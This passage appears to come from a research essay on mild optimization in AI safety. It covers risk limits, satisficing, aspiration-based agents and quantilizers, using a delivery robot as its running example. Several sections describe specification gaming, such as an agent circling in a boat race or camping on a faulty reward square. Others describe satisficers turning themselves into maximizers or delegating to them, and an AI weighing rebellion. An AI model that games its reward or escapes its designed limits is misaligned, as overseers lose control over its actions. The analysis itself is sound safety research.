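Wagner and colleagues object to a positive limit where a violation would be catastrophic, because it permits harm, but they accept one for soft constraints such as battery use or wear and tear. They also argue that using a limit such as 25, which is common in Safety-Gymnasium, confuses what the task requires with a setting of the learning algorithm. Their ban on catastrophic violations applies only to the finished policy, since they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm.

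The opposing argument is that a limit of zero risk leaves no useful solution in an uncertain world. Huemer makes a matching objection to duties that tolerate no risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's description of people who must always minimize the risk of killing someone, "huddled in the corner, not daring to move". A robot has the same problem if people can behave unpredictably or its brakes can fail.

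Wagner and his co-authors prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the ideal version of their method approaches the lowest cost any policy can achieve and the highest reward available at that cost. This is what the designer wants if some useful policy has zero cost. If none does, the method still gives safety strict priority over reward, so the delivery robot goes back to its charger.

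Zero limits therefore work best for things the agent fully controls. Whatever the people around it do, the robot can avoid locking a door or choosing a speed above walking pace, but it can't guarantee that nobody will walk into it. For outcomes that depend on other people or on chance, a positive limit allows for a risk that would exist anyway. Wachi and colleagues also let the limit depend on the application, noting that stricter constraints usually reduce reward.

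The objection that a positive limit permits harm is still partly right. A robot with a limit of 0.002 would raise its risk from 0.001 to 0.002 for one extra parcel, because risk up to the limit doesn't count against a plan. A designer can correct this by adding a modest penalty for risk, which gives the robot a reason to prefer the safer plans within the limit.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

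Moral philosophers have had a similar dispute. Absolutists hold that certain acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the consequences. But people often can't be sure whether an act is one of these, so many defenders of absolutism propose that an act is forbidden if the probability that it breaks the rule is above some threshold.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, had already raised Huemer's objection that two acts can each stay below such a threshold but together exceed it. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, retells their example. Two skiers are heading down a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. The rule lets you kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and you don't know whether either skier realizes the danger. Suppose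 the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either skier alone, but shooting both carries a 17% chance of killing at least one innocent person.

One reply is to apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything a person does. Huemer answers that this would forbid almost any criminal justice system. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the combined risk over millions of trials would be far above it. The standard of proof might also depend on who sat on the jury, because jurors who had already convicted someone would have used up part of the risk they were allowed.

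A different reply applies the threshold to the risk each individual faces. Huemer gives a counterexample with a threshold of 10%. A soldier can end a war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. The soldier can also end it by destroying one of ten enemy cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids shooting the man but permits destroying a city, because each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10%.

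Tarsney prefers to judge each choice separately, so you may shoot both skiers. But if you could only hit them with a single bullet that kills both, you would face one choice with a 17% risk, and the rule would forbid it. Tarsney accepts this odd result, but argues that absolutists must accept a similar one somewhere. A thousand independent risks of 0.01 give a probability of about 0.99996 that at least one innocent person dies. Anyone who permits one such risk must either permit all thousand or explain where to stop. A lifetime "moral risk budget" would set a limit, but it would forbid one person to take a risk that another may take, merely because the first had already taken more risks.

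Budgets are less awkward for robots, because an engineer who gives a robot a yearly allowance is making a practical decision about an acceptable total and doesn't have to claim that morality works in calendar years. But a robot that has used up its allowance by June can take no further risk until January, so a budget that allows plenty of work early in the year can still cause inactivity later.

Philosophers have also struggled to say what the threshold should be. Tarsney derives one from stochastic dominance, the principle that you shouldn't choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint a house, but you would rather watch a game. If keeping a promise outranks any enjoyment and breaking one is worse than any boredom, helping dominates watching the game once the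 probability that you promised reaches 0.5. Tarsney concedes that 0.5 seems far too high for serious wrongs, such as punishing an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter principles. It would also be too high as a limit on the probability of collision for a robot that works near people.

Barrington shows that a threshold can also fail if it applies to each outcome separately. Two commanders each want to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of going astray, and each ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.003. If the first missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians, so that commander must cancel the test. If the second goes astray, it will hit either a building with 99 civilians or one with 101, and each outcome has a probability of 0.002. The second commander ignores both outcomes and goes ahead. A designer who sets a separate limit for each hazard can make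 the same mistake, whereas a limit on the probability of any violation applies to the full 0.004.

Barrington proposes Filtered Maximization, which resembles a limit combined with a penalty. It first rules out every act whose expected violations are too serious, whatever its benefits. It then chooses the act with the highest expected value from those left, still counting possible violations as bad. In one example, killing someone has a value of −10 million and an act's expected value from violations must be at least −1,000, so the highest permitted risk of killing one person is 1 in 10,000. Two cars with risks of 1 in a million and 1 in 10 billion both pass. A limit alone would treat them as equally acceptable, but Filtered Maximization chooses the safer car if they are otherwise identical.

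With a limit of 0.002 and a penalty of 1,000 deliveries per collision, the delivery robot without control of the doors would choose the slow route, which scores 7 after the penalty. If someone found another route with eight deliveries and half the risk, the robot would switch to it. Raising the penalty to 10,000 would send the robot back to the charger even though the slow route is still within the limit, so combining a limit with a penalty works only if the penalty is modest.

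## Stopping at good enough

A limit on risk sets how safe the delivery robot must be, but the robot still makes as many deliveries as the limit allows, even if that means locking everyone out of the corridor. A designer might prefer a robot that stops looking for better plans once it has one that does the job. This is the aim of mild optimization.

Taylor and colleagues want such an agent to achieve its goals fairly well and with fairly high probability, using plans only as clever as that requires. They mention two existing practices with a similar effect. Engineers often stop training a model before it fits its training data too closely, and game developers limit how far ahead a computer opponent searches so that people can enjoy playing against it. Penalizing excessive optimization directly is harder because, as they wrote in 2016, there was no clear way to measure it.

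### Simon's satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a rule for stopping at good enough in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), though safety wasn't his aim. He suggested that people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, examine their options one at a time and take the first satisfactory option. Economists usually assumed that people know all their options, can work out the consequences and can rank every outcome, but Simon argued that there was no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complex. He later named his rule satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", and an agent that follows it is a satisficer.

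Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, although any seller would prefer the second. But offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller may have to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether $25,000 will follow. A seller who knew the probability of every future offer could calculate the best price to hold out for each day. Simon thought real sellers instead start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

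Stopping at a good enough option can save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one. There are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play sixteen moves from such a position, and he needed to examine fewer than 100.

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon stressed that satisficing lets people choose with reasonable amounts of calculation and very incomplete information. Bostrom later suggested it as a way to restrain an AI that might have ample computing power and information. The change of purpose matters because a powerful agent can easily keep searching after it finds a good enough option, whereas people stop partly out of necessity.

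### Three rules that share a name

People use "satisficing" for three different rules, and each fails in a different way. To compare them, suppose the delivery robot has to make at least five deliveries in a shift with a collision risk of at most 0.002.

One rule gives the robot a score of 1 if it makes at least five deliveries without a collision and 0 otherwise, and the robot maximizes its expected score. The robot therefore leaves the charger, because staying there always scores 0. However, like the AI that had to paint one car pink, it still gains from making success more certain, so it locks the doors if it can.

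Another rule is to accept any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold. The robot then gains nothing from extra certainty, but the rule doesn't exclude extreme plans. Taylor and colleagues imagine telling a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% probability of success. A plan to make as many paper clips as physically possible could easily meet that requirement. Bostrom acknowledges this flaw.

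An agent that only has to meet a threshold for its expected result can also accept an extreme gamble. A commenter on a forum post about satisficers considers an agent that needs an expected total of nine paperclips. It could accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. Capping the count at nine before calculating the expected value rules out this gamble, but it doesn't discourage the agent from making too many.

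In a draft of his paper, Simon (1953) listed three thresholds a decision maker might use: a minimum score in every possible outcome, a minimum expected score, or a maximum probability of falling below some score. The last has the same form as a chance constraint. These thresholds only separate acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, so a designer has to add a way of choosing among the acceptable plans.

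Simon's answer was to take the first acceptable option, so the result depends on the order of the search. A house seller receives offers in a definite order, but Simon admitted he had no theory to predict the order in which a chess player considers moves. Taylor and colleagues note that satisficing would work well if an agent found easy strategies before extreme ones. But an extreme strategy can be the easy one. In the mazes described earlier, blocking the other robot was far simpler than taking turns, so a search from simple to complicated strategies would probably find blocking first.

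The delivery robot's choices under the three rules are:

| Rule | If it can't control the doors | If it can control the doors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the probability of success | Slow route | Lock everyone out |
| Accept any plan that passes | Slow route | Slow route or lock everyone out |
| Take the first plan found that passes | Slow route | Whichever of these it finds first |

A robot that examined plans in random order would lock the doors on half its shifts. That is better than the robot with only a risk limit, which locks them on every shift, but it doesn't solve the problem. Arbital recommends combining mild optimization with a low-impact requirement and a small, clearly achievable goal, since a mild optimizer may find an easy plan that has terrible effects.

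The five-delivery minimum is also essential. With only the risk threshold, staying at the charger would pass too, and a robot that found that plan first would choose it. A designer who wants to avoid needless inactivity therefore has to specify both how much work and how much safety is enough.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that even a well-chosen threshold may not keep an agent mild if the agent can change its own program. Let U be the agent's score. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one, so

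E[U if a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U if a satisficer of U exists].

Suppose a satisficer has a complicated strategy that would reach its threshold. It could instead turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the strategy, which should work at least as well. If rewriting itself is simpler than the strategy, then becoming a maximizer is the easier way to reach the threshold. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless an extremely well-programmed ban prevents such tricks. He made an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer.

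A commenter supplied an example in which the rewrite is the only thing that works. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected prize of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine is enough for her, so her expected prize is

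½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below her threshold. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect exactly nine. Becoming a maximizer before the toss therefore passes Sally's test, and staying as she is does not.

Other commenters objected that Sally could commit in advance to refusing the first offer. That would avoid the rewrite, but she would then play the game as a maximizer does. Another objection is that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. This seems right to me, and it means that the post's title claims too much. In general, the argument shows only that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, and it may never become one. But a designer who wants a guarantee can't rely on the order in which the agent considers its options.

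Arbital explains the problem by distinguishing two properties of decision rules. A rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of continuing to use it, and reflectively stable if the agent would approve of only that rule. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer may be as willing to build a maximizer as another satisficer.

The agent doesn't have to rewrite itself completely. Arbital points out that, at many steps in the agent's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random high-ranked one. The delivery robot might hand its route planning to a separate program that finds the most deliveries within the risk limit. That program's plan would be to lock the doors, which would pass both thresholds.

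According to Arbital, this concern doesn't apply to an agent that reasons only with fixed, known procedures that never maximize, provided that it builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. A delivery robot with a fixed planner might meet these conditions. An agent that writes and runs new programs would not, since it can create a maximizer without changing its own code.

### Aiming for a range

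One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested giving an agent a score of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This gives the agent a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, which would overshoot the range. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents around target values and ranges, called aspirations. For example, a climate-managing AI would aim to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Unlike a satisficer, which treats more as better but stops early, an agent with this kind of target can also fail by going too far.

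The simplest version aims for an exact expected total. In an example from the SatisfIA team's introduction to the method, an agent can buy either one apple or none on each of two days, and its target is one apple. It proceeds as follows:

1. It works out which totals each action leaves possible. Buying nothing on the first day leaves a total of 0 to 1, and buying an apple leaves 1 to 2.
2. It gives each action a target within that range, here the midpoints, 0.5 and 1.5.
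3. It picks one action with a target at or below its own and one with a target at or above it, then chooses between them at random so that the average is right. Here it tosses a coin.
4. It passes the remaining target on to the next day. Either way, that is half an apple, so it tosses a coin again.

SatisfIA proves that this procedure achieves the target on average if the agent predicts the world correctly and the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could achieve. Individual runs can still miss the target. This agent gets no apples in a quarter of runs and two apples in another quarter.

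SatisfIA warns that a climate AI could hit a target temperature on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Its procedure therefore looks for intermediate actions. A later version also replaces the exact target with a range, so that the agent doesn't need an unusually precise policy.

A range leaves the agent many acceptable policies, while a maximization goal usually leaves only one or a few. SatisfIA aims to use this freedom to pick safer policies, according to general criteria such as how much the agent changes its surroundings. Much of the safety has to come from these criteria, because a range can still allow harmful plans. If the delivery robot's range is five to eight deliveries, the nine-delivery plan is ruled out, but the robot could still lock everyone out and stop after eight.

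Writing good criteria turns out to be hard. SatisfIA describes an agent that needs 14 apples by the end of a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. The team tried two simple criteria meant to discourage extreme actions:

- **Keep the target near the middle of what is still achievable.** An agent that follows this as closely as possible harvests the maximum of six apples on each of the first two days.
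- **Keep each day's harvest moderate.** This agent harvests nothing for four days, then has to collect two apples on the fifth day and six on each of the last two.

Adding the two criteria together still produces an agent that harvests six apples on the first day. SatisfIA attributes the failures mainly to these criteria accounting for only one step ahead, and it proposes others that include later steps. One measures the expected distance between the world's initial and final states. Minimizing that distance could repeat the mistake of the sushi agent described earlier, whose penalty also used the starting state for comparison.

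So strict optimization of the safety criteria can bring the original problem back, and SatisfIA explicitly says so. If the combined criteria leave something out, they are one more badly specified objective. The team recommends that the agent choose partly at random, with

probability of action a ∝ exp(−β L(a)),

where L(a) is how badly the action does on the safety criteria and β sets how strongly the agent prefers low values. A very large β amounts to strict minimization. To avoid having to guess β, a designer can instead fix the odds between the most and least likely actions.

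How much randomness helps depends on the other options. Suppose that faulty criteria rate locking the doors as the safest plan, and the designer has made the robot ten times as likely to choose it as any one ordinary plan. If the slow route is the only alternative, the robot locks the doors on ten shifts out of eleven. If there are 999 ordinary plans, all rated equally bad, it locks them on only about 1% of shifts. Randomness protects against faulty criteria only when ordinary plans greatly outnumber extreme ones. It also has a drawback when the criteria are right, because the agent will sometimes choose a worse plan.

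As of spring 2024, the project was still working on theory, prototype software and simulations in simple test environments. It assumes that programmers write the decision procedure by hand, rather than that it emerges from training. It leaves aside the possibility that an agent gets another system to maximize for it, so it does not yet answer the concern about self-replacement.

### Targets out of reach

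A satisficer also needs something to do when no option is good enough. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied this with a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The learner gives each option the value

(share of past choices) × (average reward so far − target)

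and picks the option with the highest value. When an option beats the target, the learner sticks with it. When every option falls short, all the values are negative, and a rarely tried option looks better because its small share shrinks the shortfall.

If the target is unreachable, the learner never settles on one option. Suppose two options give average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and the target is 1. The shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.5, so the two values balance when the learner picks the better option five times in six. It keeps picking the worse one the other sixth of the time, however much evidence it gathers. With a target of 0.7, it would settle on the better option.

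Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options whose probabilities of giving a reward were drawn at random. They measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. With the target fixed at 1, regret grew linearly over time. Regret was lower for a learner that reduced its target toward the best option's average reward as it became clearer that the other options were worse. This learner's target never rose above its original value. The experiments covered only simple choices in an unchanging world, with no penalties for unsafe choices, and the method for lowering the target has not been proved optimal.

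When its target was impossible to reach, this learner kept trying options instead of stopping. A robot that reacted the same way to an impossible safety target would keep trying plans that it already had good evidence were dangerous.

Simon described how an agent whose search fails can either lower its aspiration or look for more options. Suppose the delivery robot has to make nine deliveries at a risk of no more than 0.002 and hasn't yet thought of locking the doors. The slow route allows too few deliveries, and the direct route is too risky. If the robot lowers its target to eight, it will take the slow route, whereas if it looks for more options, it may discover that it can lock the doors.

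Lowering the target is safer here, but the designer has to decide which target the robot may lower. If it can relax the risk limit, it may eventually take the direct route. If it can only reduce the number of deliveries, it stays within the limit, and when no useful plan is safe enough, the delivery target falls to zero and the robot stays on the charger. That caution is justified by the test set out at the start.

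Simon also expected aspirations to rise when good options are easy to find, and he thought that in the long run this might amount to choosing the best option. That may suit a business, but it would defeat the purpose of mild optimization. If a robot had a target of eight deliveries a week and raised it whenever the target was easy to meet, it would soon be aiming for nine.

### Risk-averse utility

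Another approach leaves the agent a maximizer but changes its utility function. Forethought, a research organization, proposes AIs with diminishing marginal utility, which value each extra unit of a resource less than the one before. If an agent's utility is the square root of its resources, it prefers a certain 4 units, with a utility of 2, to a 10% chance of 100 units, with an expected utility of 1. Such an AI might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of attempting a risky rebellion, though Forethought accepts that this won't work for an AI that is almost certain to succeed. One reader suggested that diminishing utility would also stop an AI from using up the world's resources to check that it had finished its task. I doubt it would be enough by itself, since the agent would still gain expected utility whenever more checking raised its probability of success.

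## Choosing at random among good ordinary actions

A satisficer accepts any plan that passes its threshold, however strange. A quantilizer also settles for less than the best plan, but it favours plans that a trusted source would ordinarily choose. Jessica Taylor introduced this design in *Quantilizers* (2016).

### The procedure

The designer supplies a score U(a) for each action a, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution b(a), which gives the probability that the trusted source would take action a. The source might be a person doing the same job. The quantilizer then follows these steps:

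1. Rank the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the list, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. Discard every action below that point.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, giving each a probability of b(a)/q.

If the last action on the shortened list takes the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. If several actions tie at that point, a formula in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) splits the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

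With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the trusted source. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximizer that considers only actions the source might take.

Suppose people have operated the delivery robot by remote control for many shifts, and the designer uses their choices as the base distribution. The designer sets q to 0.1 and tries two scores. The delivery score counts deliveries but gives zero to any plan with a collision risk above 0.002. The safety score is the probability that a shift has no collisions.

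| Plan | Operators' choices (base distribution) | Quantilizer with the delivery score | Quantilizer with the safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the charger | 30% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Take the slow route | 50% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Take the direct route | 19.99% | 0% | 0% |
| Lock everyone out first | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Under the delivery score, locking everyone out ranks first with nine deliveries, and the slow route ranks second with eight. Locking everyone out takes up only 0.0001 of the available 0.1, so the slow route takes up the other 0.0999. Dividing both by 0.1 gives the percentages in the table. A maximizer with the same score would lock everyone out on every shift, while the quantilizer does so about once in 1,000 shifts.

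Under the safety score, locking ranks first again, but staying on the charger ranks second, so the robot almost never leaves the charger. Its operators left it there on only 30% of shifts, so quantilizing has made it idle more often than it was under them. Quantilizing makes extreme measures rare because they are rare in the base distribution, but it doesn't prevent paralysis, because doing nothing is usually an ordinary action. To get the robot moving, the designer has to include the task in the score.

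The designer could instead change the base distribution. If the operators had left the robot on its charger only once in 1,000 shifts, then under the safety score the robot would stay there on 1% of shifts and take the slow route on nearly all the others. But if the designer got this result by deleting idle shifts from the records, the robot would also rarely stay on its charger when it should.

### What the guarantee covers

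A quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its base probability. To see why this matters, let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Then

E[c] under the quantilizer ≤ Σ (b(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × E[c] under the base distribution.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, states that the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1 and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

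Suppose the office loses 1,000 hours of work each shift the doors are locked. Human operators rarely lock them, so the average loss is 0.1 hours a shift. With the quantilizer that uses the delivery score, the loss is one hour a shift, and with a maximizer it is 1,000. The quantilizer limits the loss even though the designer never thought of the doors, which a risk limit alone could not do.

The guarantee is relative to the operators, so it is weaker when they take more risks. Their collision risk averages about 0.0025 a shift because they often take the direct route. The guarantee by itself would allow a risk of 0.025, far above the limit of 0.002. The limit built into the delivery score keeps the robot's actual risk near 0.001, so the designer needs both the guarantee and the limit.

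Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. Suppose the designer requires that expected cost never exceed 1/q times its base value, whatever the hidden cost function is. The cost could fall entirely on any single action a, so the probability of each action can be at most b(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the best expected score under these caps by giving the top-ranked action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

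The theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about the hidden cost except that it can't be negative. A designer who knows that closed doors are a problem can do better by adding a cost for closing them, as described earlier.

The assumption that hidden costs are never negative is reasonable when counting safety violations, but ordinary actions can also have hidden benefits. Suppose the operators choose equally often between two plans, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden harm of 1,000. On average, they do no harm. But if the harmful plan scores slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses it every time. MIRI lists, as a known weakness of quantilizers, that they do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

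*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about hidden effects. If hidden benefits have an upper limit but hidden harms don't, quantilizing is best. If harms have a limit but benefits don't, either maximizing the score or imitating the source does better than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

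### Choosing q

Lowering q raises a quantilizer's score, so a designer who looks only at the score will be tempted to keep lowering q. The next table shows the result for the delivery robot. The last column subtracts 100 deliveries for each locked shift, as a stand-in for the harm that the score omits.

| q | Shifts with the doors locked | Average score | Average score minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
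| 1 | 0.01% | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 8.00 | 7.90 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 8.01 | 7.01 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 8.10 | −1.90 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 9.00 | −91.00 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from lowering q to 0.5. At that point the slow route makes up almost all of the top half, and lowering q further mainly increases the share taken up by locking. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, warns about this pattern. The designer has a setting that seems to improve performance but also increases risk, and failure may come suddenly.

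*Embedded Agency* suggests choosing q by working backwards from an acceptable risk. If hidden harm averages k under the base distribution and the designer will accept an average of r, q should be k/r. In the table, the operators' lockouts lose an average of 0.01 deliveries a shift, so a designer who will accept a loss of 0.1 should set q to 0.1. But k is hard to estimate because it measures harms the designer hasn't identified, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to do it.

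A rough guess of k is enough for this robot. Under Carey's version of the guarantee, the true average is at least the average score minus k/q. A q of about 0.5 maximizes this lower bound for any k between 0.0001 and 4 deliveries a shift. If k is above 4, the bound is negative for every q, and the designer would do better to leave the robot switched off. Most tasks won't have such a clear gap between ordinary good plans and extreme ones, so the best q will depend more on k.

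A designer can also set the cut-off by score, keeping every action that scores within some margin of the best. With a 20% margin, the delivery robot keeps both locking the doors and taking the slow route. It chooses between them in proportion to their base probabilities, so it locks the doors on 0.02% of shifts. With a 10% margin, it keeps only locking the doors, so it does that on every shift. A cut-off by score therefore puts no fixed limit on hidden harm.

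Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) discuss a boat-racing game in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. An agent found that going in circles without finishing the race scored more than winning, but only by about 20%. They speculate that an agent willing to give up 20% of the score could choose at random from many ways of winning.

### Choosing the base distribution

A designer can trust a base distribution that includes some bad actions, because it only has to be trustworthy on average. *Embedded Agency* compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be fine, even though nobody has inspected each apple.

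The usual suggestion is to draw the base distribution from records of human behaviour, often using a machine-learning model trained to imitate that behaviour. But if the model can predict with near certainty what a particular person will do, almost all the probability falls on one action, and the quantilizer has almost nothing to choose from. The designer can widen the distribution by including many people, or the different plans one person might have tried if something else had come to mind first.

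Treating every plan as equally likely is a poor substitute. Suppose a program lists 1,000 plans for the delivery robot, of which 999 are slight variations on locking the doors and one is the slow route. With equal probabilities and q = 0.1, the robot locks the doors on every shift. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example with two states, a good one and one whose reported reward is high but whose true reward is zero. Only one action leads to the good state, and many lead to the other. An agent that randomizes over actions therefore spends nearly all its time in the worthless state, while one that randomizes evenly over the two states spends half its time in the good one.

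Basing the distribution on human behaviour also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If people succeed at a task once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 succeeds at most once in 100,000. To succeed reliably it needs a q of one in a million or less, and the guarantee then allows a millionfold increase in hidden harm. A quantilizer can't distinguish a rare brilliant action from a rare disastrous one, since both have a low base probability and a high score. This limit seems more serious than losing one delivery a shift, because people often want AI to do things they can't do themselves.

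The base distribution also affects whether a quantilizer hands its work to a maximizer, which was a weakness of satisficers. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. The argument works when the trusted people would not delegate to a maximizer themselves. But suppose the robot's operators use route-planning software on 5% of shifts, and an upgrade lets it lock doors. Running the software now ranks first, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 runs it on half of all shifts. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds other agents.

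### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee applies to a single decision, and when an agent quantilizes repeatedly, the increases can multiply. Suppose the robot damages the floor of the slow route only if it takes that route ten shifts in a row. Operators who choose independently each shift would take the slow route on all ten shifts about 0.1% of the time, while the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so 99% of the time. The quantilizer makes the damage about 1,000 times likelier, although it makes the slow route only about twice as likely on any one shift.

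With T separate decisions, a harm that depends on the whole series can become up to (1/q)^T times more likely. If the harm adds up across decisions, the total grows by a factor of at most 1/q. Assuming that harm adds up this way is convenient but can be badly wrong. Imagine an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with both equally likely in the base distribution. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. No single trade does any harm, but a particular sequence could write a dangerous program. An AI that quantilized each trade separately would be very unlikely to write one, but a safety argument based only on single trades would also apply to an AI that wrote one deliberately.

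The robot could avoid the multiplication by quantilizing once over the whole year's plan. The tenfold limit would then cover every harm, including damage to the floor. But the top 10% of the operators' years are not much better than their average year. If operators choose a route independently on each shift, they take the slow route on about 125 of 250 shifts in an average year, and on an average of about 139 in the top 10% of years. The robot would make around 1,100 deliveries that count toward its score, compared with 2,000 if it quantilized each shift. So the designer has to choose between a strong guarantee and a useful robot, unless the hidden cost has some structure the designer can exploit.

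Vanessa Kosoy found a compromise for Markov decision processes, in which hidden penalties attach to states and add up over time. Her agent compares how much of its time it would spend in each state with how much a trusted policy spends there. It then maximizes

expected reward − η × (the largest ratio between the two),

where η is the average hidden penalty under the trusted policy. The ratio plays the part of 1/q, so the agent in effect chooses its own q. If the agent might visit a state that the trusted policy never visits, the ratio is infinite, and the agent rejects that policy. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) shows how to find the best policy with linear programming, a standard optimization method, in a time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. However, the calculation requires a known model of how actions change the state. The model would also have to count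 consecutive trips along the slow route, or it would miss the damage to the floor.

Everitt and colleagues show that a simpler approach, ranking whole policies by reward and picking at random from the best, can fail. If one faulty state gives a very high reward, and there are many ways to reach it and return to it, the top policies may all exploit that state, so picking at random among them gives no protection. Their solution ensures that the candidate policies get their rewards from different states, but they say it is impractical because it needs too much data, memory and computation.

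### Whether a quantilizer is a maximizer in disguise

One objection is that quantilizing amounts to maximizing with a short output. Suppose a quantilizer chooses from the top fraction q = 2^−n of plans, and a fixed list contains plans sampled at random from the base distribution. A plan from that top fraction will usually appear within the first few multiples of 2^n entries. Giving its position takes about n bits, so a maximizer that may output slightly more than n bits can do at least as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution favours short computer programs, any plan that a maximizer could describe in n bits has a base probability of at least roughly 2^−n, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will do at least as well. A q of 0.1 corresponds to about three bits, and a q of one in a million to about 20. By this argument, quantilizers are inadequate because safety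 researchers had already found restricting an AI's output inadequate.

The reverse part of the argument depends on a base distribution over programs. It fails if the distribution instead describes what people ordinarily do, because a plan can be easy to describe and still be very unusual. Two bits are enough to name any of the delivery robot's four plans, so a maximizer limited to two bits locks the doors on every shift. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 locks them on 0.04% of shifts.

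The comparison also measures scores, not the hidden costs that the guarantee covers, and two agents with similar scores can do very different amounts of harm. Still, the objection is a fair warning to anyone who plans to draw from random programs or to make q so small that almost any plan could qualify.

### Early experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid of 25 squares. Between one and four goal squares gave a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Empty squares gave 0.1. The quantilizing agent explored the grid, then picked at random from the squares whose observed reward was above a threshold. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and with a version of Q-learning that chooses more randomly. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

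| Agent | 1 goal square | 2 goal squares | 4 goal squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with more randomness | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the faulty square. Quantilizing did better at every threshold, especially when good squares outnumbered the faulty one, though its results varied widely between runs. All three thresholds lie between the reward for an empty square and the reward for a goal, so in theory they select the same squares and should give about the same result, roughly 0.45 with one goal. The actual figures were lower and quite different from each other, which suggests the program didn't follow the theoretical rule closely.

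The theory behind the experiment applies to agents that can reach any state and stay there, in worlds with plenty of high-reward states. If at most 0.1% of states are faulty, the quantilizing agent loses on average no more than about 0.06 reward per step, out of a possible 1. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can lose nearly all of the possible reward.

Carey tried more complex tasks with human demonstrations. In each one, the agent received a score that only partly matched what the designer wanted:

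- **Mountain Car.** A car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. Carey recorded 901 demonstrations.
- **Hopper.** A simulated robot should travel forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
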